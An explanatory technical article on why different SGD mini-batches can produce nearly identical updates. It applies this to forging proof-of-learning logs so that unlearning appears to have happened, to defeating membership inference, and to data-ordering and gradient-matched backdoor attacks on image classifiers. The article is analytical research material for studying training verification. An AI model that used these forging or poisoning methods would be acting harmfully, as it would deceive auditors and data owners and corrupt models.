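# Why different mini-batches can produce nearly identical training updates

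## What does one training step compute, and what counts as a match?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard procedure for training neural networks, starts from a model with random settings and improves it over thousands of small steps. Each step uses only a few training examples, called a mini-batch or batch, and those examples affect the step only through an average. Two different batches can therefore change the model in almost the same way, just as two groups of people can have the same average height.

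This matters mostly for record-keeping. A company may record which examples it used in each training step, and outsiders may want to rely on that record to check whether the company used someone's data. If a different batch would have produced the same step, the record can list the wrong examples and still look correct. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses this possibility to argue against the usual ways of verifying that a model has "forgotten" data, and much of the later work responds to it.

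### The update rule

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A small image classifier has tens of thousands of them. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly, so moving the parameters a short way in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Each example has its own gradient, called the per-example gradient, which depends on the current parameters.

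SGD takes a batch of b examples, computes their gradients, averages them, and subtracts a small multiple of the average from the old parameters:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, t counts the steps, ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient for example i, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that the trainer chooses. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and each example normally appears in one batch per epoch.

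Different batches can match because averaging the gradients discards the information about what each example contributed. But each gradient also depends on the current parameters θₜ, so batches that match at one step may not match at the next.

### Two batches that match once

A model with two parameters shows both effects. It predicts wx + c for an input x, and its loss is half the squared error, ½(wx + c − y)², where y is the correct answer. If r = wx + c − y is the amount by which the prediction overshoots, the gradient with respect to (w, c) is (rx, r).

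The model starts at w = 1 and c = 0. Batch A contains the (x, y) examples (2, 1) and (0, −1), and batch B contains (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The model's prediction is 1 too high on all four examples, so each example's gradient is (x, 1). The inputs average 1 in both batches. The table gives the gradients at the start and after one step with η = 0.1.

| Batch | Example (x, y) | Gradient at w = 1, c = 0 | Gradient at w = 0.9, c = −0.1 |
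|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1.4, 0.7) |
| A | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.9) |
| A | average | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.8) |
| B | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 1) | (1.125, 0.75) |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 1) | (0.425, 0.85) |
| B | average | (1, 1) | (0.775, 0.8) |

No example in A has the same gradient as any example in B, but their average gradients are equal, so both batches take the model to w = 0.9 and c = −0.1. Someone who saw only the parameters before and after the step could not tell which batch was used.

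The first step moved w to 0.9, and at the new parameters the two batches no longer match. The average gradient for w is now 0.7 on batch A and 0.775 on batch B. In general, this average is 2w + c − 1 on batch A and 1.25w + c − 0.25 on batch B, so the two differ by 0.75(w − 1) and are equal only when w = 1. The average gradient for c is w + c on both batches, so it always agrees.

So a match is specific to the parameters at which it was found. If batch A comes up again at the second step, passing off other data in its place requires a new substitute. The batch {(1.5, 0.65), (0.5, −0.65)} works here because its average gradient at the new parameters is (0.7, 0.8). But its labels were finely tuned to produce that gradient, and someone choosing from an existing dataset may find nothing that fits so well. It is harder to determine whether exact matches of this kind exist for real neural networks,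 and most experiments look for near matches.

### The training log and how a checker uses it

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the kind of training record discussed here so that a model's real owner could show the work that led to it if a thief copied the finished model. The trainer saves the parameters at regular intervals (each saved copy is a checkpoint), along with the indices of the examples in every batch, a cryptographic signature of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.

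A checker loads one checkpoint, fetches the batches that the log lists, redoes the updates, and measures how far the result lies from the next checkpoint in the log. When the log has a checkpoint for every step, the test for a step with claimed batch Bₜ is

$$\lVert \theta_{t+1} - U(\theta_t, B_t) \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$$

where U is the update rule above, the double bars denote ordinary Euclidean distance, and ε is the tolerance. Thudi and colleagues call a log valid if every step in it passes. They also point out how modest a conclusion this supports. A pass shows that the claimed batch could plausibly have led to the next checkpoint, and other batches might pass too.

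In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the checker redoes only the few intervals in each epoch where the parameters moved furthest, because a faker's shortcuts should be easiest to detect there. Recent schemes replay training in much the same way but specify more of the computation. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) requires the customer to publish the data order, random seeds, learning-rate schedule and numerical precision before training starts. The trainer must also store the internal state of the optimizer (the program that applies the updates) where the replay depends on it.

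Rerunning the whole training and comparing the final models is a poor test, because even an honest rerun can end up far from the original. Jia and colleagues trained an image classifier for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. When they repeated the full run with the same starting parameters and batches, the distance between the resulting model and the original was 0.955 times the distance between the original and a model trained independently from scratch. When they restarted from the logged checkpoint at every step, the largest discrepancy was about 0.001 times that distance.

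Those restarts have a side effect that helps a cheat. Suppose a false batch lands slightly off the recorded checkpoint. The next test begins from the recorded checkpoint, and the small miss never carries over. (If the log has a checkpoint only every hundred steps, the miss does carry through the rest of that interval.)

Jia and colleagues designed the log to guard against a thief who has only the final parameters. Thudi and colleagues consider cheating by the model's owner, who has the entire log. The owner can forge the log by leaving all the checkpoints unchanged and replacing each batch that contains an unwelcome example with a substitute whose update is close enough to the original. In a 200-epoch run, an example normally appears in 200 batches, so erasing it takes 200 substitutes, each matched at the parameters of its own step.

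Researchers differ somewhat on what a substitute batch may contain. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the checker picks a training step at random and the forger must produce another batch for it. The new batch must differ from the original in at least one example, and every example must be a legitimate input (for images, pixel values between 0 and 255). The checker then recomputes the step on its own hardware and applies the tolerance. An owner who wants to hide particular data has to do more than change one example, because the substitute must contain none of that data. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) is more permissive about where examples come from, allowing the forger to use points from outside the original dataset, including artificial ones.

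### Unlearning and membership inference

Two ideas from privacy research explain why an owner might bother.

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term should apply only to methods whose result is at least approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained without that data. A forged log can make it look as if the owner retrained the model without that data, even though the model has not changed.

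Membership inference means guessing from a model whether a given example was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) describes the typical method, which is to compute a score, such as the loss on that example, and compare it with a threshold. Suliman and colleagues note that the model's owner could try to refute such a guess with a forged log that omits the example.

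### Reading the error figures

The quality of a match comes in two units, and it is easy to mix them up. The matching error is a distance between parameters: how far the substitute's result lies from the recorded next checkpoint. The gradient difference is the distance between the two average gradients, G for the original batch and G′ for the substitute. For plain SGD, and leaving rounding aside, the conversion is simple because both updates start from the same place:

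$$\lVert (\theta_t - \eta G) - (\theta_t - \eta G') \rVert_2 = \eta \, \lVert G - G' \rVert_2$$

At the second step of the toy example, the gradient difference is 0.075 and η is 0.1, so the matching error is 0.0075. Thudi et al. and Suliman et al. both used η = 0.01 and reported distances between parameters, so an error of 10⁻⁶ in their results corresponds to a gradient difference of 10⁻⁴. Dixit et al. use ε for the gradient difference and δ for the distance between parameters, so their ε is not directly comparable to the ε in the earlier papers.

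The matching error therefore depends on the learning rate, which is unrelated to how alike the batches are. For the same pair of batches, reducing the learning rate by a factor of ten reduces the error by a factor of ten.

The conversion also fails for some other optimizers. Adam, a widely used one, rescales each parameter's gradient according to that gradient's recent history, so no single factor links the two units. Su and colleagues avoid relying on parameter distances partly because clipping and scaling can shrink a deviation's effect on the parameters. Their checker compares the gradients of one declared batch at two sets of parameters, the trainer's and its own. This is a different quantity from the G − G′ above.

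Even in a known unit, an error of 10⁻⁶ is hard to interpret by itself, partly because the error per parameter depends on how many parameters there are and how the error is spread among them. Suliman and colleagues used a digit classifier with 61,706 parameters. An error of 10⁻⁶ spread evenly over all of them would be about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per parameter, but an error of 10⁻⁶ in a single parameter would give the same total distance.

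A natural way to judge the error is to compare it with the length of the step. In the toy example, batch A's second step has a length of about 0.106, so the substitute misses by roughly 7% of the step. A tiny error could still be a large share of the step if the step is also tiny, as tends to happen once the model fits its training data well and the gradients are small.

Jia and colleagues used a much larger reference distance, the one between two models that different parties trained independently. They wanted the tolerance to be larger than the discrepancies from honest recomputation but smaller than this distance. That upper limit makes sense for ownership disputes, where the question is whether two models are related. It seems far too loose for identifying which batch produced a single step, because one step normally covers only a tiny part of the distance, whichever batch is used.

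Their suggested rule of thumb, which sets the tolerance to the average size of a few updates, has a similar problem when the log has a checkpoint for every step. A claimed batch with a gradient of zero would pass whenever the real step was of average length or shorter.

Thudi and colleagues did not settle on a value for ε and said that the right one probably depends on the case. Suliman and colleagues propose a much stricter standard, that a substitute should count as convincing only if its matching error is about as small as the reproduction error. The reproduction error is the discrepancy that floating-point arithmetic causes when someone honestly recomputes the step from the original batch.

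## Why do averages over different examples come out so close?

Whether a substitute batch can match a training step to within the reproduction error depends on how far apart two batch averages usually are. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each example. A substitute can also share most of its examples with the original batch, and examples that the model already handles well have small gradients that barely affect the average. These effects shrink the distance at different rates, so how to interpret a small matching error depends on which of them produced it.

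### Averaging

With the parameters fixed, the gradients of all the examples in the data scatter around their mean, μ. The total variance, σ², is the average squared distance between one example's gradient and μ. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) gives the standard result that the average gradient over a batch of b independently drawn examples also has mean μ. Its variance is only σ²/b, so it typically differs from μ by σ/√b.

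Two independent batches, with average gradients G and G′, miss μ in unrelated directions, so their variances add:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G - G' \rVert_2^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{b} + \frac{\sigma^2}{b} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{b}$$

Multiplying the square root of this by the learning rate gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the two updates, ησ√(2/b). If we set σ = 1 for convenience and η = 0.01, the distance is about 1.4 × 10⁻³ for batches of 100 and 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for batches of 10,000, so using 100 times as many examples brings the updates only 10 times closer.

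Real training usually draws batches without replacement from a dataset of size D. McCandlish and colleagues note that the variance then scales with 1/b − 1/D, which reaches zero when the batch is the whole dataset. This reduction doesn't help a forger who must avoid every example in the original batch. If the original batch has more than its share of unusual examples, the remaining data has less, so the two batch averages tend to err in opposite directions. This exactly cancels the reduction, and the variance of the difference between the averages is still 2σ²/b.

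*Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) directly checks the 1/b law on Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The experiment drew 200 batches at each of eight sizes from 2 to 256 and estimated the gradient for each batch from small changes in the parameters. The variance fell as 1/b over the whole range.

*The Impact of the Mini-batch Size on the Variance of Gradients* (Qian and Klabjan, 2020) derives a more complicated dependence for deep networks, a polynomial in 1/b. Its calculation traces the gradients back to the initial weights, so it includes the effect of earlier batches on the parameters. The simple law applies to a substitute at a given checkpoint because the parameters are fixed there.

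### Keeping most of the batch

Suppose the substitute keeps b − 1 of the original examples and swaps one, with gradient g, for another, with gradient g′. The shared examples cancel and the distance between the updates is exactly

$$\frac{\eta}{b}\,\lVert g - g' \rVert_2$$

Two randomly chosen examples have gradients about √2σ apart, so swapping one for the other typically moves the update by √2ησ/b. Swapping r examples at random moves it by about ησ√(2r)/b. The table again uses σ = 1 and η = 0.01.

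| Examples swapped | b = 100 | b = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A tenth of the batch | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The distance falls as 1/b, where b is the batch size, if the number of swapped examples stays fixed, but only as 1/√b if their share of the batch stays fixed. An owner who wants to hide one person's record therefore gains much more from large batches than one who wants to hide half the dataset. Suliman and colleagues describe a single swapped example's effect as "drowned out" by the others.

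Replacing one example in a batch of 10,000 with a randomly chosen one gives a matching error of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, so an error of this size is no evidence that the forger found an example resembling the one removed.

A forger can do better by choosing g′ close to g, and near-duplicates are an obvious place to look. Thudi and colleagues prove that if a small change in the data changes the update by at most L times as much, then data within ε/L of the original gives an update within ε. But the data need not be similar. Suliman and colleagues found that the distance between two images did not correlate with the matching error.

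### Examples the model already fits

The straight-line model from earlier shows why some gradients nearly vanish. Its gradient for each example is (rx, r), where r is the prediction error, so any example on the line has a gradient of zero, whatever its x. Any two such examples are interchangeable at that step.

Classifiers behave similarly. A typical classifier gives each class a probability, and its loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Suliman and colleagues write the gradient with respect to the network's final scores as the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others). The length of this gradient is at most √2(1 − p), which is 0.71 when p = 0.5 but only 0.014 when p = 0.99. The gradients for the earlier layers come from multiplying this one by weights and activations, so they shrink with it. When p is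 near 1, the loss is also close to 1 − p, so a low loss tends to go with a small gradient.

For a single swap, the distance between the updates is at most η/b times the sum of the two gradients' lengths, even if the gradients point in opposite directions. If both lengths are 0.01, the distance is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ for a batch of 100, compared with 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for a typical pair when σ = 1. Suliman and colleagues found that the error tended to be smaller when the model's loss on the removed example was low, which fits this account.

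This helps less early in training, when the model fits almost nothing, so a forger has to deal with an example's large early gradients as well as its small late ones. It also helps less with examples that stay hard to fit throughout training.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gradients Look Alike*, found a related pattern in a version of SGD that limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to protect privacy. Correctly classified examples had stronger privacy guarantees than misclassified ones, because well-trained models reach states where large clusters of examples produce similar updates. Outliers had weaker guarantees, and they are probably also the hardest examples to replace in a log.

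### Close compared with the step itself

These distances look much less impressive next to the length of the step.

A batch average consists of the shared part μ and a random error of typical size σ/√b. McCandlish and colleagues call the ratio σ²/‖μ‖² the (simplified) gradient noise scale. It is the batch size at which the random error is as large as the shared part. Writing N for it, the typical distance between two independent updates, divided by the typical length of one update, is

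$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2/b}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/b}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + b/N}}$$

When b is far below N, the distance between the two updates is about 1.41 step lengths, the same as for two perpendicular steps of equal length. The updates then have almost no direction in common and lie close together only because both are short. The distance falls to one step length at b = N and to 0.14 of a step length when b is a hundred times N.

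Measured noise scales are often large. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, recorded them over more than 400 training runs. They reached about a million tokens for GPT-style language models and tens of thousands of images for image classifiers, but only hundreds of images for image-generating diffusion models. With a noise scale of 10,000 images, two random batches of 128 would differ by about 1.4 step lengths. The largest language-model batches in the study held about two million tokens, and at a noise scale of one million, two of those would still differ by 0.8 of a step. (These ratios are for plain SGD steps. The study itself used a variant of Adam.)

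Trainers also have little reason to use batches far above the noise scale, because doubling the size of such a batch doubles the computation but barely improves the update, as McCandlish and colleagues explain. So an efficient trainer would avoid most of the batch sizes at which any two random batches nearly agree.

The noise scale also rises during training as the loss falls, so late in training the updates from two batches can be closer in absolute terms but differ more relative to the size of the step. A checker with a fixed tolerance on the parameter distance would detect only the drop in absolute difference.

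### The proof that large batches allow forging

In their 2021 paper, Thudi and colleagues use the averaging argument to prove a theorem about whole training logs. They assume that two datasets, D and D′, consist of batches whose examples all come independently from the same distribution, and ask whether batches from D′ can replace those from D at every step.

The proof starts with one batch and fixed parameters. Let u be the expected result of the update. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative random quantity exceeds a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by the threshold. Applied to the squared distance between the batch's actual result and u, it gives

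$$P(\text{distance from } u \ge \varepsilon) \le \frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2} = q$$

(Thudi and colleagues define σ² as the variance of the updated parameters, so their formula has no separate η².)

If the original batch and a substitute both land within ε of u, the triangle inequality puts them within 2ε of each other. The original does so with probability at least 1 − q. If D′ contains n batches, the chance that all of them miss is at most qⁿ, so at least one lands close enough with probability at least 1 − qⁿ. Multiplying these two bounds covers one step. For logs of at most m steps, and α different logs, the proof takes the largest variance found at any checkpoint and multiplies over everything:

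$$P(D' \text{ can forge } D \text{ within } 2\varepsilon) \ge \left[(1-q)(1-q^n)\right]^{m\alpha}$$

This is the paper's Theorem 2. A large number of candidates, n, makes 1 − qⁿ almost equal to 1 but doesn't change the other factor, 1 − q. The proof requires both the substitute and the original batch to be near the average result u, so adding candidates doesn't improve the guarantee when the original batch is unusual.

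The large-batch corollary follows by letting b grow while n, m and α stay bounded. Then q goes to 0 and the probability goes to 1 for any ε > 0. The same holds with D and D′ swapped.

Theorem 3 assumes the adversary can choose b and draw new examples indefinitely from a distribution in which every individual example has probability zero. Then, for every ε and almost every dataset D, there is a larger finite dataset containing D that a completely separate finite dataset can forge. The paper's case against using logs to verify unlearning depends on this result.

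### How large the batches would have to be

The theorem is of little use at ordinary batch sizes. With σ = 1 and η = 0.01, q equals 10⁻⁴/(bε²). For ε = 10⁻⁶ this is 10⁸/b, so the bound on the probability of a miss is 1 or more, and guarantees nothing, until b exceeds 10⁸. Even then, the bound only covers a match within 2 × 10⁻⁶. A match within 10⁻⁶ needs ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷, which raises the threshold to 4 × 10⁸ examples per batch.

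Even the typical distance, ησ√(2/b), only falls to 10⁻⁶ at b = 2 × 10⁸, so the crudeness of Markov's inequality isn't the main reason for these numbers. If σ is anywhere near 1, averaging alone cannot explain an error of 10⁻⁶ at a batch size of a thousand. Overlap between batches or much smaller gradients would have to account for most of the agreement.

Forging a full log requires a far larger b. For a single log of 78,000 steps (200 epochs of 390 steps), with a match within 10⁻⁶ at every step, the bound reaches 50% only when b is about 4.5 × 10¹³. Theorem 2 also covers every possible log. If a dataset has 390 fixed batches and training may use them in any order, with repeats, the number of possible 78,000-step logs has more than 200,000 digits. In practice, an owner needs to forge only one of them, so α = 1 is the relevant case.

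### Testing the assumptions

For an owner who wants to hide something, the least realistic assumption is that they can choose the batch size b. By the time a deletion request arrives, training is over and the log contains batches of, say, 128 examples. Theorem 3 applies to an enlarged dataset with larger batches, so it does not provide a forgery of that log, and the owner would have to train again to get matching checkpoints.

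Suliman and colleagues point out that unlimited sampling is also unrealistic, since an owner has a finite dataset and no access to the underlying distribution. They add that only finitely many digital images are possible, so individual images cannot all have probability zero. This objection seems minor, because there are so many possible images that separate samples of varied photographs would rarely share one.

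The assumption of independence also becomes a problem after the first epoch. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) states the usual assumption that the examples at each step are independent of one another and of the whole training history. This is reasonable in the first epoch, when each batch is new to the model. From the second epoch on, the parameters already depend on the examples in the batch. The model may fit those examples better than new ones, so the average gradient on training data can differ from the average on new data. Using a larger substitute batch does not remove this difference.

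The problem is much smaller if the substitute batch comes from the rest of the training set, because the model has trained on both batches. The 1/b law then describes random batches from a fixed dataset at a fixed checkpoint, regardless of how training reached that checkpoint. Dixit and colleagues similarly treat the data and checkpoints as given in their analysis, since forging begins only after training ends.

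The proof also multiplies probabilities across steps as if the steps were independent, but every step uses the same two datasets. This is easy to fix, because the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances, mα(q + qⁿ), which also goes to zero as b grows.

The corollary also treats the largest variance as a constant that does not depend on b. But the batch size affects which checkpoints the training visits, and the variance differs between checkpoints. Fazla and colleagues moved the initial parameters of three OLMo2 language models in random directions and measured the variance at different distances. The variance was roughly a constant plus a term that grew as the distance to the power 0.98 for the 100-million-parameter model and 1.49 for the one-billion-parameter model. They did not train the models for this test, so the points may not resemble real checkpoints.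 Still, there may be no single bound on the variance that holds everywhere. The corollary probably still holds, because with a fixed number of steps the large-batch runs should all stay near the path that the full gradient would take, but its proof does not include this argument.

Finally, the formulas require σ² to be finite. *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reports that a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are common, fitted the gradient noise of three image classifiers better than the bell curve. For the smallest network, the fitting error was 0.65, against 1.39 for the bell curve. The advantage disappeared when the heavy-tailed distribution had to keep the same tail exponent throughout, so the evidence is mixed. Distributions in this family, other than the bell curve itself, have infinite variance, and averages over them converge more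 slowly than 1/√b. For a tail exponent of 1.5, going from 100 to 10,000 examples would shrink the distance by a factor of about 4.6 instead of 10. A finite dataset always has finite variance, so the 1/b law for the variance still holds for it, but much of that variance may come from a few extreme examples.

### Why drawing more candidates helps little

A forger can draw many candidate batches and keep the best. How much this helps depends on the number of independent directions in which batch averages vary, here called k.

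The participation ratio is one way to measure k. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) defines it for the activity of neural networks, and the same formula works for gradients. It is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. If n directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is n, and it is lower if those n variances are unequal.

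The following is a rough estimate, not a theorem. Suppose the candidates form a cloud of radius R in k dimensions. The chance that one candidate lands within a small distance d of the target is roughly (d/R)ᵏ, because volume grows as the k-th power of distance. Among M candidates, the nearest should lie about where M(d/R)ᵏ = 1, which gives d ≈ R·M^(−1/k). For 10,000 candidates:

| Effective dimensions k | Best distance as a share of R |
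|---|---|
| 2 | 1% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Halving the distance takes 2ᵏ times as many candidates, or about a thousand times as many for k = 10 and 10³⁰ times for k = 100. At high k, the estimate somewhat understates how close the nearest candidate gets, because that candidate is still not very close and the volume argument breaks down. For a bell-shaped cloud with k = 100, the best of 10,000 candidates would be about a fifth closer than a typical one, while the estimate gives a tenth. Dixit and colleagues prove a related result for individual data points. Under their assumptions, the set of points with a nearly matching gradient shrinks as a power of the tolerance, and the power generally grows with the dimension of the data.

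A low participation ratio can also make the task look easier than it is. Suppose half the variance lies along one direction and the other half is spread evenly over fifty more. The ratio is only about 4, and a search will quickly find candidates that match the target along the dominant direction. But about 70% of the original distance remains after that match, and reducing it further requires matching the target in the other fifty directions at once. Random drawing is poorly suited to this, so a forger has more to gain from choosing examples whose errors offset one another within the batch.

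## Which experiments first used ordinary data to imitate a chosen update?

The first experiments of this kind drew batches at random, which worked because they didn't need a close match. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) studied what someone could do to a model by controlling only how genuine examples reach it. They wanted updates that pushed the model towards a particular behaviour, and a batch with roughly the right effect was good enough. Researchers trying to speed up training had already used small sets of real examples to imitate a gradient, but it was the gradient of the full dataset rather than a chosen update.

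### Damage from order alone

The attacker in this setting can reorder whole batches, regroup the examples into different batches, or repeat some examples and leave out others, but does not change the inputs or labels. They might do this by controlling the storage system or the software that draws the batches.

Order matters because each gradient depends on the parameters that earlier steps produced. In the straight-line model from earlier, batches A and B give the same first step, but training on A and then B ends at w = 0.8225, while B and then A ends at w = 0.83. Shumailov and colleagues write the result of N steps as

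$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j} \nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j}\sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\, \nabla L_k(\theta_1)$$

where Lⱼ is the average loss on batch j and ∇²Lⱼ describes how that batch's gradient changes as the parameters move. The first sum is the same in any order. The double sum depends on which batch of each pair came first, and it accounts for the whole difference of 0.0075 in the toy example.

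Calculating this term for many possible orders would take a lot of computation, so the attacker sorts the examples by loss instead, since a large loss usually means a large gradient. An attacker without access to the model trains a stand-in on the same data and uses its losses. The stand-in can be much weaker than the real model. For example, LeNet-5, a very small network, stood in for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

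The table shows test accuracy (the share of unseen examples that the model classifies correctly) when the attacker used a stand-in and interfered in every epoch after the first. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and AGNews contains news articles grouped by topic. The ranges cover four ways of sorting by loss.

| Dataset | Random order | Whole batches reordered | Examples regrouped |
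|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

The last column understates the damage because it gives each run's best result, which always came in the first epoch, while the attacker was still collecting data. After that epoch, the image classifiers mostly did no better than chance.

Shumailov and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-18 during only the tenth epoch of a 100-epoch run, using random order for the rest. The most harmful order used batches that each contained a single class. It wiped out the model's earlier progress, and performance was still worse more than 90 epochs later. Sorting whole batches from low to high loss did less harm but still left accuracy 3% lower at epoch 100.

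Smaller interventions have had much smaller effects. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose only the first 100 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy after five epochs fell from 95.9% to 95.0%. They ran each setting only once, and choosing 20 images did more lasting harm than choosing 50, so some of the drop may be noise.

### Imitating data that the model never sees

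A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when an input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. Attackers usually install one by adding altered images to the training data, such as pictures with a flag-like pattern and the label "dog", so that the model later classifies anything with that pattern as a dog. But SGD uses only the average gradient of each mini-batch, so unaltered images with a similar average gradient should have a similar effect.

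Shumailov and colleagues tested this with VGG16, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They computed the gradient that the altered images would produce, compared it with the gradients of 300 random batches of unaltered images, and trained on a batch whose gradient was a close match. An attacker without access to the model can compare gradients on a substitute model instead.

The table shows how often the trained model put test images with the trigger in the attacker's chosen class. Ordinary training gives about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, and training on the altered images themselves gives more than 99%.

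| Batch size | Flag, access to model | Flag, stand-in | White lines, access to model | White lines, stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 91% | 56% | 34% | 18% |
| 64 | 77% | 49% | 25% | 17% |
| 128 | 69% | 68% | 22% | 16% |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 78% and 83%, about the same as without the attack, so the backdoor would be hard to notice from the model's normal performance.

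The flag worked much better than the white lines, although both patterns altered the images by the same amount. How well genuine data can imitate absent data evidently depends a lot on the absent data. The flag's results also varied widely depending on which class the attacker chose, with standard deviations of 13 to 23 percentage points.

When the attacker had access to the model, the attack did worse as the batches grew. This is probably because the average gradient of a larger batch of genuine images stays closer to the mean for genuine images, which differs from the mean for altered images, so fewer candidate batches land near the target. This explanation is tentative because results vary widely between classes and the flag results with a stand-in model don't show the same trend.

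Shumailov and colleagues state that imitation is possible when the covariance matrix of the gradients is non-singular, meaning that genuine gradients vary in every direction in parameter space. A dataset with fewer examples than the model has parameters cannot meet this condition. The gradients of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 can vary in at most 49,999 independent directions, but VGG16 has millions of parameters. Genuine images therefore cannot reproduce some updates exactly, although the experiments show that an attacker often does not need an exact copy.

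A forger needs much more precision. Most of the models learned the trigger after three to five chosen batches, and each new batch could make up for errors in the previous ones. Errors mattered only if they affected how the model responded to the trigger. A forger gets only one batch per recorded step, and an error in any parameter matters. The table gives accuracies rather than matching errors, so we can't tell from it whether any batch would have passed as a substitute for a specific recorded update.

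Thudi and colleagues later applied the same basic search to recorded steps, but drew the candidates from a dataset other than the one the model was training on.

### The assumption of random order

The usual guarantee that batch gradients are right on average depends on every batch being equally likely. Shumailov and colleagues note that trainers rarely check this. They compare SGD to cryptography, where a rigged random number generator can undermine an otherwise sound system, and conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from.

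The theory for random order does not automatically apply when an adversary chooses the order. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) analyses adversarial orders for problems where one set of parameters minimises a quantity while another maximises it. Training still converges given enough epochs, but the analysis supports the finding that an adversarial order can slow it down. The paper does not guarantee convergence for neural networks in general.

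The order of examples can also help a network learn. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9973 (where numbers wrap around to 0 after 9972) and varied only the order of the examples. With either of two orders that stayed the same in every epoch, one of them random, networks reached 99.5% test accuracy within 659 epochs. With a new random order in every epoch, accuracy was 0.3% after 5,000 epochs. The task is artificial and highly regular, so an effect this large seems unlikely with ordinary photographs or text.

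A training log from any of these experiments could be accurate, since each step used the batch that the log lists. A checker who replayed the steps would find nothing wrong, but the replay wouldn't show whether the trainer chose the order of the batches at random.

### Small subsets in place of the full dataset

Matching gradients can also save computation. Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019), in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*, introduced CRAIG, which selects a small subset of the training data and weights its gradients so that their sum approximates the sum over the full dataset. Each chosen example represents all the examples whose gradients are closest to its own, and its weight is the number of examples it represents. If V is the full dataset, S the subset, gᵢ the gradient of example i and γⱼ the weight of example j, the error satisfies

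$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i \in V} g_i - \sum_{j \in S} \gamma_j g_j \Big\rVert \le \sum_{i \in V} \min_{j \in S} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert$$

CRAIG adds one example at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the bound on the right-hand side. The bound does not account for errors in opposite directions canceling, so the true error may be much smaller.

Mirzasoleiman and colleagues found that CRAIG's subsets approximated the full gradient better than random subsets of the same size. On a dataset of 581,012 examples, training a simple classifier on a 10% subset was 2.5 to 4.5 times as fast as using all the data, with similar accuracy. For neural networks, they had to select new subsets during training.

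CRAIG can weight its examples differently, which a forger usually cannot do. In the toy example, the target gradient at the first step is (1, 1). The examples (2, 1) and (0.5, −0.5) have gradients (2, 1) and (0.5, 1), with a plain average of (1.25, 1). Weights of 1/3 and 2/3 produce the target exactly. Ordinary SGD gives every example in a batch the same weight, so a forger could get these weights only by listing the second example twice in the log, which a checker could easily notice.

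*GRAD-MATCH* (Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) used orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the example that best reduces the remaining error in the combined gradient. This is closer to what a forger would want, because a new example can offset the errors of those already chosen. But to save time, the method uses only the gradients of the network's last layer, as *KAKURENBO* (2023) explains. Two batches could match in that layer and still differ in the others, which a checker comparing all the parameters would detect.

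A better gradient match doesn't necessarily produce a better model. In *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop*, Balles, Archambeau and Zappella (2023) selected part of each batch to match the whole batch's average gradient. Their selections estimated the full dataset's gradient more accurately than random ones, but across five combinations of model and dataset they did not consistently lead to higher accuracy, so similar final accuracy is poor evidence of similar updates.

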